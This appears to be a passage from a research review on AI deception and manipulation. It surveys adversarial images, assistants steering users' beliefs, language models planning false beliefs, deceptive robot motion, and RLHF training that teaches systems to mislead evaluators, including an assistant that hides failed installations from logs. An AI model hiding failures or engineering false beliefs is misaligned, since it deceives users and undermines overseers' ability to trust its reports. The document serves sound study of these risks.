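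*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments that tested that assumption. In Experiment 1, 38 people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". The changes were fairly large (ε = 32) and pushed towards the wrong label. People made errors more often than on control pictures, which carried the same pattern of changes upside down, by between 4 and 9 percentage points. One possible explanation is that the pattern covered up the parts of the picture people needed. When other participants could look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked, they still made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the controls, and Veerabadran and colleagues accept that covering up could account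 for some of the effect.

Experiments 2 to 4 used smaller changes (ε from 2 to 16) and no time limit, with nearly 400 people in each. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat.

In Experiment 2 the photograph showed a cat, and one version pushed the networks towards "cat" while the other pushed them away. People chose the first version about 4 points more often than the 50% expected by chance. But the changes might just have sharpened one picture and blurred the other. Experiment 3 therefore started from a photograph of something else, and compared a version altered towards "cat" with one altered by the same pattern flipped left to right. The effect was about 6 points. People might have been picking whichever picture looked more distorted, though a separate check suggested otherwise. Experiment 4 addressed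 this by pushing one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asking participants sometimes for the more cat-like version and sometimes for the more truck-like one. The effect was again about 6 points, and distortion can't explain why people's answers changed with the question.

With the smallest changes (ε = 2), people in Experiment 4 chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, while a network that had played no part in designing the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people is therefore real but very small. Experiment 5 suggests that the effect depends on the quality of the model. People found pictures from self-attention networks, which rely more on shape, more convincing than pictures from convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patches.

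I would be reluctant to call any of this deception, and the

 participants' other answers show why. When they had to name what a single picture showed, they made few errors even at ε = 16. They still knew that the omelette was an omelette.

### Larger shifts from robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) got much larger effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* by starting from an adversarially trained network. In adversarial training, engineers show a network pictures altered to fool it and train it to label them correctly anyway. Small, meaningless changes then no longer fool the network, and the changes that still do tend to affect people too.

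Gaziv and colleagues showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine kinds of animal was in it. When they used a robust network to alter pictures to steer people away from the correct answer, about 90% of people's answers were wrong. When they altered pictures to steer people towards a particular wrong animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size made with an ordinary network did not steer people towards the intended animal. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how much the altered pictures disrupted people's answers.

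These changes were considerably larger than Veerabadran's. Their total size was equivalent to moving every colour value by about 20 levels out of 255, whereas no value in Veerabadran's Experiments 2 to 4 moved by more than 16. The altered pictures can also contain recognisable features of the new animal. Someone who answers "dog" may then be describing the picture accurately, and would hold a false belief only if they took it for an unaltered photograph.

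### Easy options and hand-picked images

An earlier dispute gives some reason for caution. Zhou and Firestone reported in 2019 that people could often guess which label a network would give to patterns that looked meaningless. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement than the 2019 report suggested. In one experiment with 48 possible labels, nearly 90% of participants beat chance, but on average they agreed with the network on only about 10% of the images.

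They then ran their own experiments. One image was an orange curve that the network confidently classified as a volcano. "Volcano" is a sensible guess if the other options are unrelated objects, but not if they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all contain an orange curve. Over ten such images, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other options were random and 28.5% when they were close competitors, with chance at 25%. Agreement also varied by image, from well above chance for the best image of each category to below chance for the worst.

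The later experiments partly address this. In Veerabadran's Experiment 4, both questions were about the same two pictures, so a lucky choice of options can't explain the result, and the effect did not come from a few unusual images. Gaziv and colleagues picked their starting pictures at random and altered them towards every other category. But their nine animals are mostly quite different, and agreement might well fall if people had to choose between a dog, a wolf and a fox.

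In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in robust networks by generating 1,008 pictures on which a pair of networks disagreed. One network might favour "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

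The first of those results is less damning than it looks, because the average had to be 50%. The two networks always gave opposite answers to a two-way question, so each human answer agreed with exactly one of them. The result does show that none of the four networks did better than the others. Stronger evidence comes from pictures that Reznik and colleagues had designed to make other networks disagree. On those, the four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, well above chance but well short of how well people predict each other.

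This is compatible with Gaziv's result, because a network can be accurate enough to shift people's perception in most of the directions someone tries and still fail badly when someone searches for its mistakes. Its success in most directions matters more to the claim that such a model is enough to manipulate people. Dujmović and colleagues were asking whether networks see as people do. Hand-picked images and easy options are flaws in an experiment on that question, but a manipulator could benefit from both. It is hard to know in advance which images will work, though. Dujmović and colleagues found their best and worst images by testing them on people, which amounts to building a small response model.

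### An assistant that corrects beliefs

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, used a model of perception to help people. Their assistant estimates the true state of the world, predicts what the user will believe after each thing it could show them, and shows whatever brings the user's beliefs closest to its own. If b(s) is the probability that the assistant gives to state s, and q(s | o) is the probability it expects the user to give to s after seeing o, it chooses o to minimise

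D = Σ b(s) log₂ [b(s) / q(s | o)], with the sum running over all states.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of beliefs match. Suppose a blind user is in the kitchen of a four-room flat and the assistant knows this. If the assistant mentions a wall, the user still thinks all four rooms are equally likely, and D is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it mentions the fridge, the user knows where they are, and D is zero. The assistant therefore mentions the fridge, and it doesn't need to know whether the user wants food or the exit.

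Twelve people tried the method on four tasks.

| Task | The user's difficulty | What the assistant did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a handwritten digit | Sees one row of pixels at a time | Chose which row to show next | 74.2% correct, against 71.7% with rows in random order |
| Drive a simulated car | Video keeps freezing for a quarter of a second | Replaced frozen frames with predicted ones | Significantly better driving |
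| Reach a goal on a small grid | Map leaves out some objects | Chose which nearby object to mention | Significantly faster progress |
| Keep a lunar lander level | Seems to underestimate tilt | Exaggerated the tilt indicator | Significantly less tilt |

Reddy and colleagues assumed a model of the user in the digit and driving tasks, but in the other two the assistant had to learn one. A player who fires the wrong thruster may have misjudged the tilt or may have wanted to tilt. To distinguish these, the assistant collects the user's goal after each round, computes what a competent player with that goal would have done, and finds the beliefs that best explain how the user's actions differed. Once it has the model, it no longer needs to be given the user's goal. In the grid task, it also pooled data from several participants, so a model learned from people with known goals can be used for someone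 whose goal is unknown.

Players always used the lander assistant after playing without it, so practice may explain some of the improvement, although Reddy and colleagues point out that performance jumped when players got the assistant. They also never measured what real users believed, so they could confirm only in simulations that beliefs became more accurate.

### The same method with a false target

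The formula works for any b. Suppose the assistant sets b to the belief that the user is in the bedroom, while knowing that they are in the kitchen. Mentioning a bed now brings D to zero, so the assistant mentions one. This is deception in the full sense, and it uses the same model of the user and the same calculation as before.

An assistant for the lander can go from helping the player to deceiving them by changing only the tilt it displays. Suppose the player perceives only half of any tilt on the indicator. When the lander tilts by 10 degrees, an honest assistant displays 20, so the player correctly perceives 10. A dishonest assistant can use the same knowledge of the player's perception to display zero, so the player thinks the lander is level. A rule against false displays would forbid both, because the honest assistant's reading is also false.

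Requiring the assistant to show only true things would not be enough either. If the user is in the kitchen, and their map lists a plant in the bedroom but omits the one in the kitchen, the assistant can truthfully mention the plant in front of them and leave them believing they are in the bedroom.

Reddy and colleagues did not test the dishonest version on people, but other researchers have altered images both to mislead people and to help them. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used Gaziv's method to make pictures look more like their correct category. People who saw animals for 17 milliseconds named 75% of the original pictures correctly and up to 84% of the enhanced ones. Standard photo-enhancement tools made no significant difference. Talbot and colleagues also used enhanced pictures, starting with easier ones, to teach beginners to identify moths. The beginners later identified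 60% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 47% for a control group and 25% expected by chance. If altered pictures can teach people a category, they could presumably teach a wrong one. Talbot and colleagues worry that this could happen by accident, for example if a network trained mostly on pale skin gives medical students a distorted idea of what melanoma looks like.

A false belief is harder to maintain than a true one, because it usually conflicts with what the user notices next. Someone who is in the kitchen but thinks they are in the bedroom will eventually bump into the cooker. Reddy and colleagues' assistant could alter the tilt indicator but not the picture of the lander, so a suspicious player could have compared the two. A deceiver therefore has to control more of what a person sees, and for longer, than someone conveying the truth, or arrange events so that the person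 misses the conflicting evidence.

### From judgements to choices

Veerabadran's Experiment 4 also shows that a model of perception leaves out what the viewer is looking for. Shown the same two pictures, people tended to choose one when they were looking for a cat and the other when they were looking for a truck. The researchers could predict the choice because they had set the question. Outside the laboratory, someone who doesn't know what a viewer is looking for can't tell which picture the change will make them choose, the same problem the host had with the imaginary dog.

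The same point applies to actions in the grid task. If the assistant convinces a user that they are one square west of their true position, they will stop one square east of their goal, wherever it is. The assistant can therefore make every user miss by a known distance without knowing their goals. But to bring a user to a square it has chosen, it must create an error equal to the distance between that square and the user's goal, so it needs to know the goal. It could probably infer this by watching which way the user walks after each false report, but it would then have a model of the user's goal.

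An influencer could avoid the problem by altering something that nearly everyone responds to in the same way. Veerabadran and colleagues ask whether a similar attack could make a politician's face look more trustworthy, which would be useful if most voters prefer politicians they trust. They did not test this, or any effect on decisions outside the task. Some later work uses digits and faces instead of objects. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes digits generated to fall between two of a network's categories, such as 3 and 5, and a collection of 123,000 human judgements about such images. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies a similar method to facial expressions, with 22,450 judgements from 66 people. These faces are meant to make people disagree about an emotion, which is easier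 than making them all see a chosen one and much easier than changing how they vote.

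## Agents and robots that create false beliefs by controlling what others see

Someone who sees a laptop put in a drawer, then leaves the room before it is taken out, will still believe it is in the drawer. Nobody had to alter a picture or a display to create this false belief. Planning this kind of deception means predicting what the person will see and what they will conclude from it, so an observation model and an inference model seem to be enough. Researchers have tested whether language models can plan such deceptions, and others have built robots whose paths mislead people.

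### Six actions and a list of beliefs

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether language models can produce chosen beliefs in others without talking anyone round. Psychologists often test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, by telling a story and asking what a character in it believes. Slater and colleagues reversed the task. They gave the model the beliefs and asked it to arrange the events, using six actions:

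- send a character, or itself, into a room;
- take a character out of a room, to a place where they observe nothing;
- put an object into a container;
- take an object out of a container;
- move an object to another room;
- change a property of an object, such as a laptop's charge.

Characters see everything that happens in the room they are in and nothing that happens elsewhere. They can't see inside containers, so they know an object is in one only if they watched it go in. When they return to a room, they notice whatever is visible there. They never guess. These rules are a complete model of what characters observe and infer, and the instructions to human participants stated them explicitly.

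Slater and colleagues used 600 tasks, 440 of which called for at least one false belief. They built the tasks from first-order beliefs, such as "Olivia believes the laptop is in the drawer", and second-order beliefs, such as "Liam believes that Olivia believes the laptop is in the drawer". Each layer can be true or false, which gives two first-order and four second-order forms. The belief can concern an object's room, a person's room, an object's container or an object's property, so there are 6 × 4 = 24 basic goals. Slater and colleagues added 64 pairs and 32 triples, then set each of the 120 goals in five places, including a hospital, a military base and a wedding reception.

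Six models attempted all the tasks. Forty people recruited online did 15 tasks each, with one person per task. They dragged characters and objects around a picture of the rooms, because people had done unexpectedly badly in a text-only pilot. They first had to pass two practice tasks.

### Hiding a laptop from Olivia

In one of the practice tasks, Olivia must end up in the conference room, believing that the laptop is in the desk drawer when it is really in the filing cabinet. Everyone and everything starts in the same room. One solution takes four steps:

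1. Put the laptop in the drawer while Olivia watches. She now believes, correctly, that it is there.
2. Take Olivia out, to the place where she observes nothing.
3. Move the laptop from the drawer to the filing cabinet. Olivia's belief has not changed, but it is now false.
4. Send Olivia to the conference room. Even if the furniture is in there, she will see only a closed drawer and a closed cabinet.

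The other practice task is to make Olivia believe the laptop's charge is 50% when it is 100%. Anyone in the room can see the charge, so after changing it the agent has to keep her away from the laptop. Second-order tasks work similarly. If Liam sees the laptop put in the drawer and then leaves, but Olivia stays and sees it moved to the cabinet, Liam will wrongly think she believes it is in the drawer.

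The agent can do all this without knowing whether Olivia needs the laptop. Her beliefs depend on what she has seen, which depends on where she was at each step. Her wants don't affect what she has seen or what she believes. This is the basic argument that creating a false belief requires only an observation model and an inference model.

The argument must be qualified for real people, because what they want affects what they look at and how carefully they check. If Olivia has a presentation in ten minutes, she will open the drawer. A deceiver could allow for this by learning how often people in her position check, without learning why. But an inference model that treats her as a passive observer would overestimate how long the deception lasts.

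### Which models managed it

The percentages below follow from the counts, differences and variances that Slater and colleagues report. The last column covers a version of each false-belief task in which the model read a story that produced the target beliefs, then answered questions about who believed what.

| Participant | Produced true beliefs | Produced false beliefs | Answered questions on false beliefs |
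|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| Humans | 89% | 55% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | Under 1% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |

GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human participants, and it did so only at producing false beliefs. The other four models were significantly worse than people at this, but Sonnet 4.5 was not. The human baseline is rough because the participants were online workers earning about £9 an hour. Slater and colleagues expect people with more expertise and more at stake to do better. All six models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the scores probably understate what newer models can do.

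The two Haiku models, the weakest of the six, did about as well as GPT-5 on true beliefs but solved only one false-belief task between them. Slater and colleagues argue that producing a true belief also takes theory of mind, because the agent must make sure that the character sees the relevant events, but the Haiku results suggest that only a little is needed. Everyone starts in the same room, so an agent can probably often succeed by acting in front of everybody. To produce a false belief, it has to keep track of which events each character has missed.

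Knowing what someone will believe is also different from being able to plan with that knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the questions correctly for 84% of the false-belief stories but could bring about the beliefs in only 34% of the tasks. GPT-5 had no significant gap between the questions and the tasks. Part of Gemini's gap may arise because a task requires achieving every goal at once, whereas the questions can be answered one at a time. Either way, a model of perception and action can be enough for deception only if a competent planner uses it.

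Second-order beliefs were no harder than first-order ones for people or the newer models, but adding more beliefs to a task made it harder. GPT-5 succeeded in only 60% to 70% of tasks that combined three, four or five basic goals.

Slater and colleagues see it as a good sign for alignment that false beliefs were harder to create, since this suggests that models are better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones. That is reasonable for the models in the middle of the table. But the gap between honest and deceptive tasks was 34 percentage points for people and only 8 for GPT-5. The researchers note that GPT-5's gap was much smaller than the others', so the result may not offer much reassurance about stronger models.

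### Characters who never choose

Olivia has no goals in this experiment. She goes wherever the agent sends her and never acts on what she believes, so the experiment tests deception but not steering. Her "belief" is a record that the program keeps of what she has seen. It doesn't count as a belief under the definition that Ward and colleagues proposed, which requires an agent to act as though what it believes is true.

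Olivia's obedience matters because a deceiver in a real office would have to get her out of the room before moving the laptop. Telling her that she has a visitor might work, but only if she cares about visitors. Controlling what someone sees often requires first steering where they go, and the simulator builds in that steering by making Olivia obey. The result therefore applies best to settings where the deceiver already controls what reaches the other person, such as a display, a search result or the part of an AI system's work that a human rater is shown.

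In another respect, the characters are harder to deceive than real observers, because they never fill in gaps. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that do. The researchers showed language models truthful fragments of information connected with 1,090 rumours from six events discussed on Twitter. The fragments did not establish the rumours, but twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the rumours after supplying the missing connections themselves. A deceiver can mislead such a reader by choosing which true things to show, without staging anything false.

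### A robot that reaches for the wrong bottle

A robot can mislead people who are watching it the whole time. In *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015), a robot reached for one of two bottles while a person tried to tell which one was its target (the paper calls this its "goal"). The paper is a longer version of *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014).

Their model assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Suppose the robot started at S and is now at Q. Let V(x, G) be the cost of the cheapest path from x to target G, and P(G) the probability the observer gave to G at the outset. Then

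P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp[V(S, G) − V(Q, G)].

The term in square brackets is the robot's progress towards G. (The original formula also includes the cost of the path so far, which cancels out because it is the same for every target.) The more progress the robot makes towards a bottle, the more likely that bottle looks to be its target.

Suppose the robot wants the right-hand bottle, reaching either bottle from the start takes 10 units of effort, and the observer initially thinks the robot is equally likely to want either one. The robot moves left to a point where reaching the left bottle would take 7 more units and reaching the right one would take 9. It has made 3 units of progress towards the left bottle and 1 towards the right, so the observer now gives the left bottle a probability of e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 88%.

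To deceive the observer for as long as possible, the robot looks for the path that maximises

∫ P(decoy | path up to time t) dt,

where the decoy is the bottle it doesn't want. It starts from a straight line to its real target and bends the line a little at a time, keeping the changes that make the decoy look likelier. The result is an exaggerated sweep towards the wrong bottle, followed by a turn back. Two other versions of the objective keep the bottles equally likely for as long as possible, or switch between suggesting one and suggesting the other.

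The calculation uses where the bottles are, what the observer has seen and how the observer expects robots to move, but not what the observer wants. It consists of an observation model and an inference model, and it is simple because it assumes that the observer sees the entire path.

Dragan and colleagues tested the computed path with a disc moving across a screen. They showed each of 234 people one clip, which stopped at an early, middle or late point, and asked where the disc was heading. The computed path misled people significantly more than a straight line did, and almost as much as one designed by a professional animator. Towards the end of the path, however, 65% of viewers identified the true target. In a comparison of the three strategies with 313 people, the exaggerated path fooled the most people, as the model had predicted, and the switching path fooled the fewest.

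The method also worked with a physical robot arm. People's explanations suggest that the model described their reasoning correctly. Those who were fooled said that the first movement "seemed like an inefficient motion if the robot were reaching for the other bottle". A few guessed correctly from the start because they reasoned less well than the model assumed and misunderstood how the arm's joints worked.

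People can misjudge where a path leads without being deceived, though, which is why the comparison with a straight line matters. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), a study of similar methods, people who had seen a quarter of a path did little better than chance at identifying its destination, even when the path wasn't deceptive. But the deceptive paths kept misleading people until they had seen three-quarters of the route, and worked better with five possible destinations than with three.

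### After being fooled

Dragan and colleagues then tested what happens when a robot keeps doing this. A person who notices that the robot always suggests the wrong one of two bottles can choose the other. In a six-round experiment, 51 people guessed the disc's target halfway along each path and then saw where it went. The exaggerated path fooled everyone in the first round, while the ambiguous one fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, the ambiguous path was significantly more deceptive, though the difference over all six rounds wasn't significant. People seem to adapt, but the size of the effect is uncertain with so few participants and rounds.

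A third strategy did better than both. It began with a deceptive path and then suggested either the decoy or the real target at random, with equal probability. Someone who always trusts the robot is right half the time, and so is someone who always distrusts it. People tended to keep trusting it, so it fooled them in the rounds when it suggested the decoy.

This strategy is the first that depends on what the person wants. Dragan and colleagues derived it from a game in which the person gains a point for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess, and the robot's score is the reverse. They could safely assume that people wanted to guess correctly, because guessing was the task. A robot could also have arrived at a similar strategy by using a response model, based on records of how often people trust it after being fooled. But the simple model of inference was no longer reliable once people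 had started to learn about the robot.

People can adapt to a robot's deception only if they recognise it. In a separate game, 12 participants tried to grab the bottle before the robot did, and the robot deceived them once. Five of them thought the misleading movement was unintentional, and three of those attributed it to the way the arm had to move. Trust in the robot fell after the deception, even though the robot had broken no rules.

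Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, extended the contest to 400 rounds against a neural network that learned the true target after every round. Fixed deceptive paths soon stopped working. A planner that adjusted to the network's latest guesses also became less effective, because the network had changed again by the time the new path was ready. Cao and colleagues' planner instead learned how the network tended to change and planned for its next version. It kept the probability that the network assigned to the true target lower than any rival planner did, though its paths were slightly longer.

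The planner gained a better inference model, one that covers learning as well as belief, but it still had no information about what the observer wanted. After every round, it also received the exact probabilities that the network had given to each target, an advantage that a deceiver seldom has with a person.

### Which false belief is worth causing

One objection to treating any of this as manipulation without knowledge of goals is that a deceiver has to choose which false belief to create, and most false beliefs are useless to it. *Military Deception* (2012), the doctrine of the US armed forces, tells planners to consider what the target will see, think and do, and to ask for intelligence about the individual decision-makers. It says the aim is to get the target to take specific actions, "not just to believe certain things". The Marine Corps doctrine of 2024 raises similar questions, according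 to *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024).

The 2012 doctrine gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War. Nearly 17,000 US marines waited on ships off Kuwait and held conspicuous landing exercises, which kept at least seven Iraqi divisions on the coast while the main attack came by land. A model of what Iraqi commanders could see and how they would interpret it could predict that they would expect a landing. Predicting that they would therefore keep troops on the coast also requires assuming that they wanted to hold Kuwait, which was obvious but is still a fact about their goals.

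In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin (2011) give a robot a model of the person it deceives, including the actions open to that person and how much the person gains or loses from each outcome. In their example, the robot hides in one of three corridors from an enemy soldier, who gains 10 points for finding it and loses 10 for failing. The robot lays muddy tracks to another corridor so that searching there looks like the soldier's best choice. They accept that some deception doesn't need all this information, such as camouflage, which depends on the observer's vision. Colour, for example, doesn't help against a robot that sees in infrared.

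The robot needs only a rough estimate of what the soldier wants. Suppose it is in the left corridor and lays tracks to the centre one. The soldier is looking for the robot with probability q, and otherwise wants to avoid it. A soldier looking for the robot follows the tracks and misses it, while one avoiding it picks the left or right corridor at random and runs into it half the time. The chance of an encounter is therefore (1 − q)/2, compared with 1/3 if there are no tracks and the soldier picks at random. The tracks help whenever q is more than 1/3, and a robot on a base under attack can be confident of that without knowing anything about the particular soldier.

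A deceiver needs to know even less about a person's goals when it gains from any mistake the person makes. Dragan's robot succeeds whatever the person does, as long as they fail to identify its target in time. In a further test by Cao and colleagues, simulated pirates chased the planner towards whichever destination the neural network rated most likely. A planner trained only to hide its destination also sent pirates the wrong way, because the researchers had set a fixed rule for turning the network's predictions into a chase. The pirates caught all the planners more often as the network improved, but they caught Cao's least often.

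*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that tries to inform some observers and mislead others, when each sees only part of its route. The robot can head for a decoy while a hostile observer is watching, or stay out of that observer's sight. Its planner represents each observer by the area they can see and a number from −1 to 1 for how hostile or friendly they are to the robot's purpose. This number is the planner's only information about the observers' motives. The planner uses it to determine whom to deceive, and uses Dragan's model of inference to determine how.

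The objection is right that a deceiver with a purpose usually needs to know something about what people want, though often only something crude. But the system that carries out the deception doesn't need to know it. Slater and colleagues chose the false beliefs, and GPT-5 worked out how to produce them, with no purpose of its own in misleading Olivia about a laptop. They worry that someone with bad intentions could set an agent's goals in the same way. Even if the assistant had no model of people's goals, that person could decide which false belief would be useful and leave the assistant to arrange what the victim sees.

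## Evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did

Companies train many AI systems on human evaluators' judgements of what the systems do, and the evaluators often see only part of it. A system trained this way can come to mislead its evaluators without planning to, and even without a model of them, because training reinforces whatever looks good to them.

In an early case, OpenAI was training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and people judged videos of its attempts. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts that the evaluators sometimes thought the hand was grasping the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

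*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method in which people compare pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour and pick the better one. A program learns to predict their choices, and the system learns by trial and error to do what the program predicts people will like. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot complex new behaviours. Developers now use versions of this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train most well-known language models.

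The robot hand had no model of the people watching. Some of its attempts happened to place the hand between the camera and the ball, and people mistook these for grasps. Training then made such attempts more common. The program that predicts people's choices is a response model, but it covers only their ratings, not their reasons for them. Kumar and Garrabrant expected a similar process when inspectors keep sending back designs that look flawed.

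It's debatable whether the hand deceived anyone, because nothing in it represented what people thought. But the movement persisted because people misread it, so their false belief was not an accident. Under Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition, the hand arguably intended that belief, because if people had been certain to think it was holding the ball whatever it did, it could have scored just as well by doing something else.

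### What the evaluator sees, believes and scores

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this kind of training rewards. Let s be everything that happens while a system does a task, and let G(s) be the return, which is the total value of those events to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file. From this they form a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability they give to each sequence of events s′ that could have produced it. Their estimated return is

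G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), with the sum running over all possible s′.

O is a model of what the evaluator observes, B is a model of what they infer from it, and G is a model of their goals. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator usually prefers whichever of two attempts has the higher estimated return (G_obs), but sometimes errs at random. If the same events always produce the same observation, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons trains the system to maximise the average of G_obs, when it should maximise the average of G.

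An evaluator can overestimate a return or underestimate it. Lang and colleagues use these two errors to define two ways in which a trained policy (a rule for choosing actions) can go wrong when compared with the policy that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the evaluator overestimates the policy's return by more on average, and its estimated return is higher.
- *Overjustification*: the evaluator underestimates the policy's return by less on average, but its true return is lower.

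In overjustification, the system gives up something of value to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that if the trained policy maximises the estimated return but not the true one, and the best policy maximises the true return but not the estimated one, the trained policy must show at least one of these faults. A policy's average estimated return minus its average true return equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The trained policy has a higher estimated return than the best policy and a lower true return, so this difference is larger for the trained policy. It must therefore have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation here, or less underestimation, which is overjustification, or both.

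The theorem applies however the policy works inside. It covers a system that reasons about its evaluator and a robot hand that doesn't.

### A failed installation

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant has installed one piece of software and can now try to install a second, with a 50% chance of success. The evaluator sees only a log. Successes always appear in the log, but the assistant can hide failures. The evaluator values a success at 11, a logged failure at −4, a hidden failure at −5, and stopping without trying at 1.

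If the log doesn't mention the second installation, either the assistant never tried it or it hid a failure. An evaluator who thinks these are equally likely values this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 they give to a failure they can see.

| Policy | Average true return | Average estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and log any failure | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
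| Try, and hide any failure | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

Training therefore favours hiding failures, although the evaluator would be better off seeing them. This is deceptive inflation, and the evaluator's average overestimate is 1.5. When Lang and colleagues trained a system on choices from a simulated evaluator with these beliefs, it did learn to hide failures.

Making the evaluator more suspicious would not necessarily fix the problem. Someone who is 80% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure still values it at −3.8, so the assistant still benefits from hiding failures. That changes only when the evaluator is more than five-sixths sure. An evaluator who knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would avoid the problem, because they would know what a silent log meant. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

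Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the second installation works only 10% of the time. Stopping without trying is worth 1 and trying openly is worth −2.5 on average, so the assistant should stop. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values the silent log at −4.4. Training therefore favours trying openly, even though the attempt will probably fail. This behaviour is called overjustification, and the simulated training also produced it.

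### How goals enter through the ratings

In the example of the installation that works half the time, a second evaluator might see the same log and draw the same conclusions from it but mind hidden failures much more, valuing them at −24. This evaluator would value a silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−24) = −11.5, far worse than −4. Training on their ratings would produce an assistant that logs its failures. The two evaluators have the same perceptions and beliefs, so the assistants behave differently only because the evaluators want different things.

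The ratings have therefore given the assistant information about goals, even if nothing inside it represents what the evaluator wants. The same is true of the robot hand. If people had wanted it to stay away from the ball, the same movement, filmed from the same angle, would have received bad ratings.

A system trained on ratings doesn't need to work out which false belief is worth causing, because each rating is the evaluator's own judgment of what they think happened. Deceptive inflation is therefore poor evidence that a model of perception and action is enough to manipulate people. It shows that a system can act on information about people's goals without modeling those goals.

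This also weakens the case for assistants that don't model people's preferences. A developer could build an assistant with only a capability model, find that users dislike some of what it does, and train it further on their ratings. The assistant might still have no explicit model of what users want, but it would have learned to do things that look good to them and would have the same incentive to hide its failures.

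### Working back from ratings to values

If developers knew what evaluators believed, they could reward the behaviour that evaluators thought they saw. Lang and Forré propose modelling those beliefs. If an evaluator praises a robot hand that is only in front of a ball, and the model indicates that the evaluator thinks the hand is holding the ball, developers can conclude that the evaluator likes grasping and reward grasping from then on.

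Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features, such as "the ball is in the hand", and add up how much they like or dislike each one, rather than forming a probability for every possible sequence of events. The evaluator applies those values to the features they believe are present, while the true return depends on the features actually present.

Suppose there are two features, a grasped ball and a scratched table. An evaluator gives 5 points to a video in which they believe the hand grasped the ball and left the table alone. A grasp must then be worth 5 points, but the value of a scratch is still unknown. If every video hides the table, more ratings won't determine it. Lang and Forré call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*. If the evaluator also gives 2 points to a video in which they believe the hand grasped the ball and scratched the table, a scratch must be worth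 −3. The developers can then work out that an attempt in which the hand missed the ball and scratched the table is worth −3, even if the evaluator thought it was a clean grasp and gave it 5.

More generally, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that evaluators believe they have seen. The evaluators can be wrong about any particular video, as long as the developers know what the evaluators believed and those beliefs vary enough.

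Lang and colleagues tested the earlier version of this idea on four simulated cases, including the two installations above. Ordinary training failed in all four. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck, and failed on the installation that works half the time. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant would have hidden a failure, so the ratings determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. An assistant can fit every rating while placing a very high value on succeeding with the error messages switched off.

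In these tests, the developers knew the simulated evaluator's beliefs exactly, which is impossible with a real person. Lang and Forré prove that a less exact model of those beliefs is enough if it can represent every set of values that the exact model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

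The remedy would also give developers a detailed account of what evaluators misread. Like the knowledge behind the assistant that Reddy and colleagues built to correct users' beliefs, this account could also be used to mislead people. The remedy also reveals what evaluators want, so a system with access to both the ratings and the belief model could build a model of evaluators' goals even if its designers had left one out.

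### The human simulator

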